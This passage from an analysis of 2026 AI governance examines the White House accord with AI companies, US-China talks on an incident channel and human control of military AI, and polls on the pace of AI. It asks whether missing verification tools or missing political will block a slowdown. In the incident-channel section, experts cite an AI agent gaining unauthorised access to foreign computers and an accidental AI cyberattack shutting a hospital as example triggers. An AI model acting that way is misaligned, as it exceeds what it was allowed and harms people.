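Signing demanded little of most of the 20 countries, because the companies that train the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese. Without waiting for the UN, each signatory could also require outside testing of any advanced model sold in its own market. The EU can already demand documents from developers and test their models. A small country might fear that companies would stay away, but companies would find it hard to avoid 20 countries and the EU acting together.

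### The White House accord

Eight days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) assesses the accord. CFIUS makes companies reduce the security risks of foreign deals. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

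The accord does not meet that standard. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The former official notes that lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The signatories used "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

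A lack of measuring tools cannot explain why the text says "should" instead of "will", because changing the word requires no new test. Even if the government could not seek binding promises about the level of risk, it could have sought them about procedures, which auditors can already check. It would also have needed legal authority to enforce them, as CFIUS has for foreign investment.

### What the United States and China agreed

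During Xi's visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had presented the idea as a step towards more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and does not restrain either country's AI development. The article describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example.

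The analysis lists several obstacles to a real arms control agreement on AI. Cheating would be hard to detect, states would be reluctant to disclose their capabilities, and nobody knows how large the military advantages will be. Great powers also have little interest in arms control of any kind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, although the two countries had decades of experience in verifying such limits. These are analysts' views and do not show which obstacle matters most to the officials who make the decisions.

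Even the incident channel needs some measurement. The Tribune observes that both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident was, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Negotiators could list such examples without waiting for any scientific advance.

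On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the wording quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

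There is little public evidence of the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails but gives no details. Neither Bessent's statement nor Xinhua's report, as quoted, defines an incident or includes a way to check the military pledge.

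The pledge would also be very hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer had approved a strike, but not that the officer had time to question the computer's recommendation. The two governments agreed to it anyway, much as states accepted a ban on biological weapons with no way to inspect for compliance. Governments will evidently make promises that can't be verified when those promises require little of them.

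On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. In a speech at the APEC summit later that week, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and anything that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine, which cites Fox News. He accepted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

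### What voters say

American politicians who want to limit AI would probably face little public opposition. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, which is the reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

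Other polls had similar results. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that registered voters chose rules even when told that the country might lose its lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about four in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI.

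Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a particular limit or care more about other issues. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with China. They disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so lawmakers may soon test how much political support this concern brings.

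Pollsters seldom ask whether people expect countries to cheat on AI limits. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international limit on AI. The poll is old and the group has a political agenda, but the result suggests that voters who want a slowdown could still reject a treaty without inspections.

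### Weighing the two explanations

One argument for blaming a lack of political will is that governments have not used the checks already available to them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and visits to known data centres need little or no new technology, yet the US-China dialogue has adopted none of them. Governments that badly wanted a limit could have started with these checks and improved them later.

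American export controls are further evidence that governments can set binding rules with imperfect tools. The US government tightened the controls in November despite its trouble enforcing them. The administration tolerates weak enforcement when a rule restricts China, but has refused limits that would also restrict American companies.

Defenders of the missing-tools explanation can reply that a mutual limit depends on China's cooperation, while export controls do not. They can also doubt that the simple checks would work equally well in both countries. For example, an American official might reasonably wonder whether a Chinese engineer could report a violation to foreign inspectors without going to prison.

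When Trump objects that China would gain an advantage, he may mean that China would cheat on a limit or keep training models outside any agreement. Both fears are partly about verification, because he could accept a limit more safely if he could confirm that China was complying. But he may also mean that he expects to win and does not want to share the lead.

Whether better verification could lead to a deal depends partly on how likely a government thinks it is to win the race. Suppose that winning is worth 5 to a government, losing is worth 0, and a fully verified limit is worth 3. The government would then prefer the limit if it put its chance of winning below 60%. At 50%, it would expect 2.5 from racing, so better verification could make a deal possible. At 70%, it would expect 3.5 and refuse the limit however well inspectors could check it.

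Both governments could be above that line, because each may overestimate its chances. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. In that case, new monitoring devices alone might not change either government's mind.

The table applies the same test to the main public statements of 2026.

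| Statement | Who made it | Would reliable checks answer the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can afford to slow down alone, and the tools to slow down together do not exist | Company employees | Mostly, if rivals would rather slow down than race |
| A slowdown must not let China overtake | Amodei | Partly, because he also wants to preserve the democratic lead |
| Whoever wins AI wins | Trump | Only if he doubts that the United States would win |
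| The United States opposes anything that could restrain AI | Trump | No |
| Slowing down is a way to hold China back | Global Times | No, because the objection is to the terms |
| The UN should explore a body that can enable verification | 22 political leaders | They are asking for checks, but have not accepted a specific limit |

An official could settle much of this uncertainty by naming a limit and saying whether they would accept it if inspectors could confirm the rival's compliance. Agreeing would point to missing tools as the obstacle, and refusing even with perfect inspections would point to a lack of political will. In the statements reported above, Trump, Bessent and Xi do not promise to accept a limit on that condition. Trump came close to an unconditional refusal in his APEC speech, where he rejected restraint as such, but he did not discuss verification. Three speakers are too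 few to show what other officials think, and finding out would require a search of hearings, speeches and negotiating records in both countries.

Even a clear statement might be insincere, as Nixon's demand for inspections of multiple-warhead missiles probably was. A government could give stronger evidence of sincerity by proposing a specific cap and offering to let foreign inspectors into one of its own data centres. The other side would then have to accept, suggest a different check or explain its refusal. A trial visit would not have to wait for new technology, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
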